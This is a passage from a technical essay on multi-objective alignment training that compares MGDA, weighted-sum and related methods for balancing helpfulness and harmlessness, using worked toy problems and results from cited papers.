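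Both losses reach their minimum of zero at (0, 1), which is therefore the only Pareto optimal point. But 𝓛<sub>2</sub> and its gradient are zero everywhere on the unit circle, so every point on the circle is Pareto stationary. These points are weakly Pareto optimal, since no point has a lower 𝓛<sub>2</sub>. On the circle, 𝓛<sub>1</sub> equals 2 − 2θ<sub>2</sub>, which reaches a maximum of 4 at (0, −1).

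An objective's gradient can be zero even where the objective is not minimized. 𝓛<sub>2</sub> has a local peak of about 34.4 at the origin, and its gradient there is zero. The origin is therefore also Pareto stationary, although (0, 1) is better on both losses.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues started five methods at (0.8, −0.2), where the losses are about 2.08 and 2.16. They used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.005 and counted the steps until a run came within 0.01 of (0, 1).

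| Method | How it combines the gradients | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | sets coefficients after dividing each gradient by its loss | 265 |
| MGDA-Normalised | divides each gradient by its length, as GAPO can | 319 |
| GroupDRO | shifts weight towards the objective with the higher loss | 823 |
| Uniform | equal weights throughout | 1,201 |
| MGDA | takes the shortest average | stalled near the circle |

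MGDA's vector is never longer than the shortest gradient, because that gradient is itself one of the possible weighted averages. As a run approaches the circle, the gradient of 𝓛<sub>2</sub> shrinks, and MGDA's vector shrinks with it. At (0.999, 0), MGDA gives 96% of the weight to 𝓛<sub>2</sub>, which is already close to its minimum. With plain gradient steps, 𝓛<sub>1</sub> falls at a rate of 0.012 there, compared with 8.0 if training followed the gradient of 𝓛<sub>1</sub> alone. The reported run used Adam, which rescales the steps, so these rates don't describe it exactly, but MGDA stalled in that run too.

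Equal weights were slow but reached the optimum. With a fixed positive weight on 𝓛<sub>1</sub>, the weighted sum has zero gradient on the circle only at (0, 1). So in this problem, the plain weighted sum avoids getting stuck at the non-optimal points where MGDA's adaptive coefficients can make it stop.

MGDA-Decoupled computes its coefficients from the rescaled gradients but applies them to the original ones. Near the circle, dividing by the tiny value of 𝓛<sub>2</sub> makes its rescaled gradient very long, so at (0.999, 0) more than 99.9% of the weight goes to 𝓛<sub>1</sub>. The method can leave the circle because the resulting step makes 𝓛<sub>2</sub>, the satisfied objective, slightly worse. The paper's abstract says the method finds a shared descent direction, but it doesn't at this point.

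This remedy assumes that the lowest attainable loss is close to zero, as Vári-Kakas and colleagues state in a footnote. Adding 1 to 𝓛<sub>2</sub> would leave every comparison between models unchanged, but the rescaled gradient would then be zero on the circle, and MGDA-Decoupled would stop there just as MGDA does. A preference loss fitted to the choices of annotators who disagree can't reach zero, so the assumption may well fail in alignment.

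### Refined and bucketwise stationarity

Convex losses can have the same problem if they are not strictly convex. Hu and Yu (2025), in *Leveraging Variable Sparsity to Refine Pareto Stationarity in Multi-Objective Optimization*, give an example with four variables:

$$f_1 = w_0^2 + w_1^2, \qquad f_2 = w_0^2 + w_2^2, \qquad f_3 = w_0^2 + w_3^2$$

The origin is the only Pareto optimal point. The point (0, 0, 5, 7) has losses 0, 25 and 49, but it is Pareto stationary because the gradient of *f*<sub>1</sub> is zero there. This is consistent with the convexity lemma, which guarantees only weak Pareto optimality here.

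Hu and Yu propose a stricter condition, refined Pareto stationarity, which excludes such points. They divide the variables into blocks and require the gradients to cancel within each block, with separate multipliers for each block. Only objectives that depend on a block can have a positive multiplier there. In the example, every variable forms its own block. Only *f*<sub>2</sub> depends on *w*<sub>2</sub>, so *f*<sub>2</sub> must have a multiplier of 1 in that block, and its gradient is zero there only if *w*<sub>2</sub> = 0. The same reasoning applies to the other variables, so only the origin satisfies the condition.

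Splitting the variables arbitrarily can make matters worse, as another of their examples shows:

$$f_1 = (w_1 - w_2)^2 + w_1^2, \qquad f_2 = (w_1 - w_2)^2 + w_2^2$$

These losses are strictly convex, and only the origin is Pareto stationary. At (5, 5), the gradients are (10, 0) and (0, 10). Considered separately, *w*<sub>1</sub> seems to need no change if all the weight is on *f*<sub>2</sub>, and *w*<sub>2</sub> seems to need none if all the weight is on *f*<sub>1</sub>. An algorithm that updates the variables separately can therefore stop at (5, 5), where both losses are 25, even though both are zero at the origin.

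Hu and Yu avoid this by drawing a graph that links each objective to the variables it depends on. They merge the variables on any loop in the graph into one block, and repeat this until no loops remain. They prove that with these blocks every Pareto optimal point is refined stationary, and that every refined stationary point is stationary in the ordinary sense. If each loss is strictly convex in the variables it uses, every refined stationary point is also Pareto optimal.

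The refined condition is little help for a language model, because helpfulness and harmlessness usually depend on all the same parameters. The graph is then full of loops, all the parameters end up in one block, and the refined condition becomes the ordinary one. For the same reason, it excludes nothing in the unit-circle problem. It could exclude bad points if each objective had some parameters of its own, such as a separate adapter, but even then it would guarantee optimality only under convexity.

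*Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Hoang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also divides the parameters, but to save memory. Software for training on several processors already handles gradients in chunks called buckets, and the paper's method runs MGDA or a similar algorithm on each bucket separately. Its version of MGDA converges to bucketwise Pareto stationary points, where the gradients cancel within each bucket but the multipliers can differ between buckets.

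Bucketwise stationarity is a looser condition than Pareto stationarity. Any multipliers that cancel the full gradients also cancel them in every bucket, so every Pareto stationary point is bucketwise stationary, but other points can be too. If *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> in the last example were in different buckets, (5, 5) would be bucketwise stationary. Even with strictly convex objectives, a bucketwise stationary stopping point need not be Pareto optimal.

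Hoang and colleagues prove that every nonzero update of bucket-level MGDA improves all objectives to first order. They also analyse a bucket-level version of CAGrad, which searches near the average gradient for the direction that maximizes the smallest improvement across objectives. It stops only where the gradient of the average loss is zero, so its stopping points are Pareto stationary in the ordinary sense.

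In practice, the looser condition seems to have had little effect on benchmark scores. Hoang and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models with eight languages as the objectives, and varied the buckets from single layers to the whole model. For a given algorithm, average scores varied by at most 1.3 points. The default buckets reduced peak memory on the four-billion-parameter model from 55.2 to 39.1 gigabytes. However, similar scores don't show that the runs reached either kind of stationary point, and languages may conflict less than helpfulness and harmlessness do.

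### The best case: policies that can be set freely

The strongest argument for the guarantee comes from reinforcement learning, where the attainable rewards can form a convex set even if the objectives are not convex in a network's parameters. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token.

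Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study policies that do not change over time. Such policies are called "stationary", but the term is unrelated to Pareto stationarity. The paper assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. The policy can use any probability distribution over actions in each state, independently of the other states. Under these assumptions, the paper proves that the set of attainable expected rewards is convex, so for any two policies, some policy achieves exactly the average of their expected rewards on every objective. Many researchers had believed that this set was irregular.

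The result is easy to see with a single step. In the earlier example with responses X, Y and Z, the expected rewards are the probabilities of X and Y, so the attainable set is a triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). A model that always gave the same response could reach only the corners. With several steps, a change in one state also affects which states come next, so averaging two policies' probabilities does not generally average their expected rewards. Lu and colleagues instead show that if a policy does not maximize any weighted sum of the rewards, including sums with negative weights, small changes can move its expected rewards in any direction. A series of such changes can trace the whole line between two attainable points.

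In this setting, Pareto stationarity implies weak Pareto optimality if the policy has some chance of visiting every state. The multipliers combine the objectives into one weighted reward that no small change to the policy can increase. By a standard result, a policy is optimal for a single reward if no change to its actions in any one state improves it. The stationary policy therefore maximises the weighted reward, so no other policy can be better on every objective.

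If the model could set the probability of every complete answer separately, a stationary point would be fully Pareto optimal for the usual alignment objectives when each has its own KL penalty, as in *Beyond Compromise*. Expected reward is linear in these probabilities and the KL penalty is strictly convex, so each objective is strictly concave, and maximising it is equivalent to minimising a strictly convex loss. If the model instead had one freely adjustable score per answer, with softmax converting the scores to probabilities, each DPO loss would be convex in the scores and a stationary point would be at least weakly Pareto optimal.

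Even then, a nearly stationary model could be far from Pareto optimal. Suppose a softmax model without a KL penalty gives response Z 98% of the time and X and Y 1% each. Both expected rewards are 0.01, although 0.5 on each is attainable. The shortest average gradient is only about 0.012 long, because changing the scores hardly affects probabilities that are already close to zero. A model that gives each response a third of the time has expected rewards of 1/3, but its shortest average gradient is about 0.14 long. By this length, which is the measure used in the convergence theorems, the first model is closer to stationary even though its expected rewards are much lower.

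Convexity also doesn't determine which trade-off an algorithm reaches. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) uses a measure called the Pareto suboptimality gap, which is zero at every Pareto optimal policy. An algorithm that reduces this gap to zero could therefore end at any of them.

The proof by Lu and colleagues does not carry over to a neural network with shared parameters, because changing the probabilities in one context usually changes them in others. Suppose a model writes two words, each "yes" or "no", and a single parameter sets the probability *p* of "yes" for both. One objective rewards "yes yes" and the other "no no", so the expected rewards are *p*² and (1 − *p*)². At *p* = 0.5, both are 0.25. A policy that could base the second word on the first could pick a word at random and repeat it, earning 0.5 on each objective. With the shared parameter, the reward pairs (1, 0)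 and (0, 1) are attainable but their average is not, so the attainable set is not convex. Real networks can take earlier words into account, but they can't set the probabilities in every context independently.

Even if the set of attainable rewards were convex, a Pareto stationary point might not be Pareto optimal, because the theorems for language models concern gradients with respect to the network's parameters. Suppose there are two possible answers, one earning 1 on both objectives and the other earning 0 on both. Let a network with two layers and one weight in each, *a* and *b*, give the better answer with probability σ(*ab*). The attainable expected rewards form a line segment, which is convex. At *a* = *b* = 0, the derivative with respect to each weight contains the other weight as a factor, so both objectives have zero gradient and the point is Pareto stationary. The expected reward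 there is 0.5 on each objective, but larger weights of the same sign bring both rewards close to 1.

Theorems for parameterised policies therefore guarantee less than the convex theory does. *Finite-Time Convergence and Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the expected rewards as functions of the policy's parameters and identifies non-convexity as an obstacle to finding Pareto optimal policies. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also treat the objectives as non-convex and guarantee an approximately Pareto stationary policy.

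## How the starting model decides which stationary point is reached

A proof that training ends at a Pareto stationary point does not show which one it reaches, and most problems have many. This is true even of convex problems, where stationary points are at least weakly Pareto optimal. For MGDA, the end point depends heavily on where training begins. A problem with two parameters, *x* and *y*, can be solved exactly.

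### Two bowls

Take the losses

$$f_1 = (x-1)^2 + y^2, \qquad f_2 = (x+1)^2 + y^2$$

Each loss is a round bowl, with *f*<sub>1</sub> lowest at (1, 0) and *f*<sub>2</sub> at (−1, 0). Both are strictly convex, so every Pareto stationary point is Pareto optimal. These points form the straight segment between the two minima, and moving along it in either direction lowers one loss and raises the other.

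The gradients are 2(*x* − 1, *y*) and 2(*x* + 1, *y*). If *f*<sub>1</sub> gets the coefficient *c*, their weighted average is

$$\big(2(x + 1 - 2c),\ 2y\big)$$

The coefficient affects only the horizontal part. When *x* lies between −1 and 1, choosing *c* = (1 + *x*)/2 makes that part zero, and the shortest average is (0, 2*y*). MGDA therefore moves straight towards the segment and never changes *x*. When *x* is greater than 1, no coefficient makes the horizontal part zero, and the shortest average has *c* = 1. MGDA then follows the gradient of *f*<sub>1</sub> alone and, with small steps, moves straight towards (1, 0).

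| Start | *f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub> at the start | End | *f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub> at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 1) | 1.04, 4.24 | (0.8, 0) | 0.04, 3.24 |
| (−0.5, 1) | 3.25, 1.25 | (−0.5, 0) | 2.25, 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 5 | (1, 0) | 0, 4 |
| (2, 1) | 2, 10 | (1, 0) | 0, 4 |

Every run that starts with *x* at or above 1 ends at the minimum of *f*<sub>1</sub>, and every run that starts with *x* at or below −1 ends at the minimum of *f*<sub>2</sub>.

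All these runs satisfy the same convergence theorem. The theorem's measure is the length of the shortest average gradient, which starts at 2 in both the run from (0.8, 1) and the run from (−0.5, 1) and shrinks by the same factor at each step. Someone who monitored only this length could not tell which run was heading for a low *f*<sub>1</sub> and which for a low *f*<sub>2</sub>.

Gradient descent on a weighted sum, by contrast, ends at the same point from any start. The gradient of *w*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub> is 2(*x* − (*w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub>), *y*), so the run ends at *x* = *w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub> and *y* = 0. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 always lead to (0.6, 0), with losses of 0.16 and 2.56. To reach MGDA's end point of (0.8, 0), a developer would have to choose weights of 0.9 and 0.1. MGDA computes these same coefficients at its starting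 point, (0.8, 1), and they stay the same throughout the run, so the starting point in effect sets the weights.

### Why initial differences persist

In the rows of the table where *x* starts between −1 and 1, both losses fall by exactly 1. This is a case of a general result that Li and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 of the GAPO paper. If two objectives have MGDA coefficients strictly between 0 and 1, the ratio of their improvements tends to 1 as the step size tends to zero.

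MGDA's vector *v* has the same inner product, ‖*v*‖², with the gradient of every objective whose coefficient is positive. To first order, a step of size η therefore improves each of these objectives by η‖*v*‖². If all the coefficients stay positive for the whole run, the objectives improve by the same total amount, and the differences between them stay the same. In the two-bowl problem, *f*<sub>2</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub> equals 4*x*, so *x* also stays the same.

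The result changes little when the step size η is finite but small. If η is at most 1/*L*, where *L* is the smoothness constant from the convergence theorems, the difference between two losses can change by at most 2*L*η times the smaller of their total improvements. For a step size of 0.01/*L*, that limit is 2% of the smaller improvement.

The objectives stop improving equally when a coefficient reaches zero. An objective with a zero coefficient improves at least as fast as the others. For example, *f*<sub>2</sub> has a zero coefficient on the way from (2, 1) to (1, 0), and it falls by 6 while *f*<sub>1</sub> falls by 2. This narrows the gap between the losses, but the run still ends at the most one-sided point of the segment.

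In alignment, the starting model has usually been fine-tuned on demonstrations and already strikes some balance between the objectives. Suppose one fine-tuned model scores 6 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 and 6. If MGDA can add 3 points to each score, the results are (9, 4) and (4, 9). Both runs may have converged, but the final models differ as much as the starting models did. The gains are equal only in the units of the rewards, so rescaling a reward would also change the outcome.

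Li and colleagues present the theorem as a weakness of MGDA, because an objective that is already close to its best value can limit the improvement of one that is still far from its own. GAPO instead makes each objective's improvement proportional to the length of its gradient, or to the square of that length (their Theorem 3.3). The starting point still affects where GAPO ends, but less than it does with MGDA. In the two-bowl problem, the version that uses the length preserves the difference between the distances to the two minima. It ends at *x* ≈ 0.52 from (0.8, 1) and at *x* ≈ −0.34 from (−0.5, 1). The version that uses the squared length preserves the ratio of the distances, and ends at *x* ≈ 0.34 and *x* ≈ −0.23 from the same two starting points.

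Their experiment with Mistral-7B gives a rough check on Theorem 3.1. On the test prompts of the training dataset, plain MGDA raised helpfulness from 2.33 to 7.34 and harmlessness from 1.78 to 5.94, gains of 5.01 and 4.16. On a different dataset the gains were 5.15 and 2.97. The theorem assumes exact gradients and concerns the training objectives, which include a KL penalty, so it doesn't predict these numbers exactly. The similar gains on the first dataset are also weak evidence for the mechanism, because Fast RL, which adjusts the reward weights by another rule, had even closer gains there, of 4.60 and 4.30. Li and colleagues used only one starting model, and they list this as a limitation because other models' initial capabilities "might affect the balance of optimization".

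### Objectives that rank every pair in opposite ways

With DPO losses, the start can settle the outcome completely. Suppose two objectives use the same pairs of answers, *a* and *b*, and one prefers *a* in every pair while the other prefers *b*. For each pair, define the margin

$$h = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(b|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b|x)}\right)$$

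The losses are then 𝓛<sub>1</sub> = −𝔼[log σ(*h*)] and 𝓛<sub>2</sub> = −𝔼[log σ(−*h*)], and their gradients are

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_1 = -\mathbb{E}[\sigma(-h)\,\nabla h], \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}_2 = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(h)\,\nabla h]$$

Training normally begins at the reference model, where the two policies are identical, so every margin is zero and σ(*h*) = σ(−*h*) = 1/2. The gradients are then −½𝔼[∇*h*] and +½𝔼[∇*h*]. Multiplying each by one half and adding them gives exactly zero, so MGDA never takes a step.

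The reference model is also fully Pareto optimal for these losses. For a single pair, the two losses add up to

$$-\log\sigma(h) - \log\sigma(-h) = \log\left(2 + e^{h} + e^{-h}\right)$$

which is lowest at *h* = 0. If another model were at least as good on both losses and better on one, its sum would be lower, which is impossible. This argument doesn't require the losses to be convex in the network's parameters, so it holds for a language model of any size.

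Even so, nobody chose this trade-off between the objectives. The losses measure changes from the reference model, so any model that serves as its own reference is Pareto optimal in this problem. That includes a model that refuses every request and one that complies with every request. Pareto optimality is the strongest guarantee that Pareto theory offers, but here it holds automatically and gives no information about how the model behaves.

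Training on a weighted sum with unequal weights would move the model. The loss on a pair is lowest when σ(*h*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>, so a weight of 0.8 pushes the model towards an implied 80% preference for *a*. Chen and colleagues' RACO paper notes more generally that MGDA may converge to arbitrary stationary points that do not reflect the user's specified trade-off.

Real objectives agree on some pairs, and MGDA can learn from these. On a pair where both objectives prefer the same answer, their losses are equal. On a disputed pair, the difference between the losses is

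$$-\log\sigma(h) + \log\sigma(-h) = -h$$

where *h* is now positive if the model has moved towards the answer that objective 1 prefers. The gap between the total losses therefore depends only on the average margin over the disputed pairs. This margin is zero at the reference model, and by Theorem 3.1 it stays at zero as long as the steps are small and both coefficients remain positive. Individual disputed pairs can move in either direction, but on average the model favours neither objective more than it did at the start.

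Most pairs in RACO's summarisation data are disputed in this way. If a developer ran MGDA on that data under the same conditions, the trained model would have the same average leaning between quality and brevity on the disputed pairs as the fine-tuned starting model.

### When a weighted sum also depends on the start

In the two-bowl problem, minimizing a weighted sum leads to the same point from any start, because the sum is strictly convex and has only one minimum. Without convexity, the same weights can lead to different points from different starts. In the earlier example with one parameter θ, each of the two losses has a shallow valley and a deep one. With equal weights, their sum has a local minimum at θ ≈ 0.34, where the losses are about 28.5 and 27.5, and a global minimum at θ ≈ 3.20, where they are about 1.6 and 2.8. Gradient descent with small steps reaches the shallow valley from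 any start below about 1.21 and the deep one from any start above that. Both end points are Pareto stationary with multipliers of one half each, but the model in the deep valley is better on both losses.

The starting model matters more when training language models, for two practical reasons. First, training often stops early. In the two-bowl problem with a step size of 0.01, gradient descent on a weighted sum takes about 35 steps to halve the distance to the final trade-off. Li and colleagues trained for two epochs, which may not have been enough to erase the influence of the start even if the problem were convex. Second, the starting model usually doubles as the reference model, so replacing it changes the objectives themselves. Even a weighted sum with a single minimum can then end at a different model.

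How MGDA's end point depends on the starting model is harder to trace in a neural network than in the two-bowl problem. Ye and Liu (2021) write in *Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent* that a key disadvantage of MGDA is that its end point depends on the initialisation and other settings in a complicated way, which makes it difficult to steer. They also note an advantage, which is that MGDA can converge to parts of a non-convex front that a weighted sum cannot find, if it starts in the right place.

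Some methods therefore choose the start deliberately. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) trains a set of models, each confined to its own range of trade-offs, and first runs an initialisation step that moves each model into its range. Without this step, the method still produced different trade-offs in the paper's experiments, but they were less spread out. On a small synthetic problem, the method without this step found no solutions near the ends of the front.

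*ParetoM$^3$* (2026) warms up by running gradient descent on the equally weighted sum of the objectives until it is near a minimum, which reduces the number of steps the main algorithm needs. Running such a warm-up before plain MGDA would make the starting point less arbitrary, but MGDA would then barely change the model, because the objectives' gradients nearly cancel there. The result would be roughly the trade-off that equal weights produce.

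### Experiments that vary the start

A limited literature search found no experiment that ran MGDA from several checkpoints of the same language model, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from experiments that change the order of training stages. Each stage starts from the model produced by the previous one, so changing the order can change a stage's starting model.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) did this with DPO on four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models acted as agents in ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky if handled carelessly, such as a request to increase a patient's medication that doesn't state the new dose. Plaut trained each model on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on one after the other in both orders, and on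 both together. For each of three random seeds, Plaut trained on half of the tasks and tested on the other half.

To measure how much of the safety training survived a later round of helpfulness training, Plaut used

$$\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

where *S* and *H* stand for the training stages in order. A value of 1 means that the helpfulness training left safety unchanged. A value of 0 means that the model ended up no safer than one trained only on helpfulness. The average was 0.84 for both values of β that Plaut tried, with individual models ranging from 0.64 to 1.05. The corresponding figure for helpfulness after later safety training was only 0.11 with β = 0.05 and 0.04 with β = 0.1, and neither differed clearly from zero.

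The same helpfulness data therefore led to very different levels of safety depending on the starting model, while safety training produced nearly the same result from either one. These runs don't isolate the effect of the starting model, because each second stage used the output of the first as its reference model. Plaut argues that this cannot explain the result, because the first stage had the same kind of penalty and moved the models much further, and the penalty was the same for both orders. Plaut also doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective, but could not rule it out as an explanation.

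Plaut also suggests that safety training may produce a model that is already close to a local optimum for helpfulness. If so, the helpfulness gradient would be small there and the model would be nearly Pareto stationary. MGDA would also make little progress from that point, even if a much better model existed elsewhere. Better models did exist. GPT-5.1 scored well on both safety and helpfulness, and its transcripts were part of the training data, but none of Plaut's training schedules produced a model that did well on both. Changing the training order mostly moved the models along a single line on which more safety meant less helpfulness, and training on both qualities at once produced another point on that line. However, the combined dataset was much smaller than the others, which may have limited that run.

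In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a related comparison for chat models. They trained a Llama 3 model with ordinary DPO, either on the two qualities in sequence or on a mixture, using preference pairs built from 16, 32 or 64 sampled answers per prompt.

| Answers per prompt | Harmless rate, in sequence | Harmless rate, together | Helpful win rate, in sequence | Helpful win rate, together |
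|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 39.6% | 54.4% |
| 32 | 97.9% | 99.6% | 34.4% | 53.0% |
| 64 | 97.5% | 99.4% | 46.4% | 54.3% |

The harmless rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but the helpful win rates differ by 8 to 19. The paper gives no error bars for these figures, though the helpfulness gap is in the same direction in all three comparisons.

Huang and colleagues also applied the same methods to two starting models, one based on Llama 3 with a harmless rate of 46.7% and one based on Mistral-7B with a rate of 20.2%. MODPO, a variant of DPO for a weighted sum of rewards, raised these rates to 56.5% and 58.1% when the helpfulness data came from the UltraFeedback dataset. Plain DPO in sequence raised them to 52.7% and 27.1%. This fits the idea that fixed weights can reduce the influence of the starting model, but the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining.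 A cleaner test would start from several fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model and use the same reference model for all of them.

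## What objective weights fix and what they leave open

Fixed weights can move different starting models towards the same result, which gives developers some control that MGDA lacks. To use that control, they need to know what trade-off between objectives a weight of 0.8 represents.

### An exchange rate between objectives

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define a weight as the amount that one unit of an objective contributes to the total. Their example is a mining operation that yields several minerals. Each objective is the expected number of kilos of one mineral, and its weight is the price per kilo. The owner can look up the prices and still not know how many kilos of each mineral the most profitable plan will produce, because that also depends on what is in the ground.

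The same is true of helpfulness and harmlessness. At a model that maximises *w*<sub>1</sub>*J*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*J*<sub>2</sub>, a small move along a smooth front leaves the sum unchanged to first order, so

$$\frac{\Delta J_2}{\Delta J_1} = -\frac{w_1}{w_2}$$

Maximizing a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, selects a point on the Pareto front where a small gain in helpfulness would reduce harmlessness by four times as much. The levels of the two objectives at that point depend on the shape of the front.

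Suppose the attainable trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness fill a quarter of a circle with radius 10. Equal weights then lead to about 7.1 on both objectives. If the highest attainable harmlessness is only 5, the region becomes a quarter ellipse, and the same weights lead to about 8.9 for helpfulness and 2.2 for harmlessness. The exchange rate between the objectives is one for one at both points. A developer who chose equal weights to get equal levels would get them only in the first case.

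### Points that no weights can reach

With two objectives and fixed weights, all trade-offs with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum means sliding this line outwards until it last touches the attainable trade-offs. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes the general case as sweeping a hyperplane, which replaces the line when there are more than two objectives. If part of the front is dented inwards, the line still crosses attainable trade-offs on either side as it passes through the dent, so its last contact is always outside the dent.

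No weighting of the two objectives selects model B from the first section's table, which scores 6 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness. B lies half a point below the straight line between A at (9, 2) and C at (3, 9), which passes through (6, 5.5). If B scored 5.6 for harmlessness, a weight of about 0.54 on helpfulness would select it.

On a continuous front the problem can be worse. In an earlier example, a single parameter set the probability *p* of "yes" for two words, and the expected rewards were *p*² and (1 − *p*)². Every value of *p* is Pareto optimal for that network, because raising one reward lowers the other. With weight *w* on the first objective, the weighted sum is

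$$w\,p^2 + (1-w)(1-p)^2$$

The weighted sum has zero slope at *p* = 1 − *w*, but that point is its minimum. With a weight of 0.8, gradient ascent moves towards *p* = 1 from any start above 0.2 and towards *p* = 0 from any start below it. In the second case, training ends up serving only the objective with a weight of 0.2. MGDA would stay at whatever intermediate value it started from, since all of them are Pareto stationary.

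In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to fixed weights in language model alignment: on a front that curves inwards throughout, only the two ends can have the highest weighted score. They also note that a weighted score can hide differences between training examples. With equal weights, for instance, an answer that scores 0.9 and 0.1 gets the same total as one that scores 0.5 and 0.5.

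Gu and colleagues write that Pareto fronts with dents may arise in alignment, but how often they do is an open question. A language model can randomize among different answers to the same prompt. If it can set the probabilities freely, the attainable expected rewards form a convex set, so the front has no dents. However, the random mixture of answers that fills a dent may not be what anyone wanted.

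### Three responses to one question

Suppose someone asks a model about doses of a dangerous drug, and the reference model has three equally likely responses. A full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. A refusal scores 0 and 1. A partial answer, which gives the usual range with warnings, scores 0.4 on both. The exact solution behind DPO also holds for a weighted reward:

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

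With β = 0.1, the trained model depends on the weights as follows.

| Weight on helpfulness | Full answer | Refusal | Partial answer | Expected helpfulness | Expected harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 42% | 16% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 79% | 11% | 11% | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 94% | 2% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 98% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The partial answer is never the most likely response. Its weighted reward is 0.4 for any weights, while at least one of the other two responses, the full answer and the refusal, always has 0.5 or more. Even with equal weights, the best case for the partial answer, its probability falls from 33% to 16%.

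The table also shows that equal changes in the weights can produce unequal changes in the result. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 increases expected helpfulness by 0.35, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds only 0.03. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, compare the weight to a dial that moves a point along the front at uneven speed. If a developer trained eleven models in this example, with weights of 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, eight of them would have an expected reward above 0.95 on one objective and close to zero on the other. To spread the models out, Jiang and colleagues estimate the length of the front and choose weights that divide it into equal parts. Their method assumes that every Pareto optimal point maximises some weighted sum, so it does not address dents.

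The weights alone don't determine the trade-off either. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the expected rewards are 0.97 and 0.02 at β = 0.05, 0.83 and 0.15 at β = 0.1, and 0.66 and 0.30 at β = 0.2. With a KL penalty, the exchange rate applies between models that are equally far from the reference model, and β controls how far training moves the model from that reference.

The reference model can matter even more. Suppose it gives the full answer 90% of the time and the other two responses 5% each. With equal weights and β = 0.1, the expected reward is 0.94 for helpfulness and 0.06 for the other objective, whereas both were 0.48 before. The full answer and the refusal have the same weighted reward, so training keeps the reference model's 18-to-1 ratio between their probabilities. To equalize the expected rewards, the developer would have to lower the weight on helpfulness to about 0.36.

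Without the KL penalty, the front is a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Any weight above 0.5 on helpfulness leads to a model that always gives the full answer, and any weight below 0.5 leads to one that always refuses. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of the two has the same weighted sum. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* discusses a similar example with two actions. It proves that when a policy may choose at random, every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum, but on a flat front the weights give little control because many trade-offs maximise the same sum. If the policy must always give the same response, some Pareto optimal policies may not maximise any weighted sum, as with the policy of always giving the partial answer here.

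### The average outcome and the average answer

On each objective, always giving the partial answer has an expected reward of 0.4, while tossing a coin between the full answer and the refusal has an expected reward of 0.5. A person might still prefer the partial answer, because the coin toss produces either a dangerous reply or a useless one.

This preference makes sense if the person applies a utility function to each response. Suppose they value each response at the lower of its two scores. The full answer and the refusal are then worth 0, and the partial answer is worth 0.4. How the two models compare depends on whether the utility function applies to the average scores or to each response.

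| Model | Utility of the average scores | Average utility of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with equal weights | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Always gives the partial answer | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Someone who asks a model one question and acts on the answer has reason to care about the average utility. The utility of the average may be more relevant to a developer who tracks how much the model helps and harms people across millions of conversations.

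A weighted sum can't express this difference, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. Both columns would therefore rank the models the same way. Roijers and colleagues give an example of a nonlinear scoring rule applied to rewards over time. One step earns rewards of (0, 3) and the next earns (3, 0). Their rule penalises shortfalls from a target of (3, 3), mainly the largest one. It gives the total reward a perfect score of 0, but scoring each step separately and adding the scores gives −3.03.

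The choice also affects training. If the developer replaced the weighted reward with the lower of each response's two scores, the formula would give the partial answer a probability of 96%. If the developer instead maximised the lower of the two *expected* rewards, with the same KL penalty, training would produce exactly the same model as equal weights. So a non-linear rule helps someone who dislikes the coin toss only if it applies to individual responses.

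### Changing the units

An exchange rate between two losses is meaningful only once their units are fixed. In the two-bowl problem from the previous section, the losses were lowest at *x* = 1 and *x* = −1. From the starting point (0, 1), MGDA and an equally weighted sum both end at *x* = 0, where each loss is 1. The table shows where each method ends if the developer multiplies the second loss by 4 and changes nothing else, with the losses given in their original units.

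| Method | End point *x* | First loss | Second loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 0.28 | 0.52 | 1.63 |
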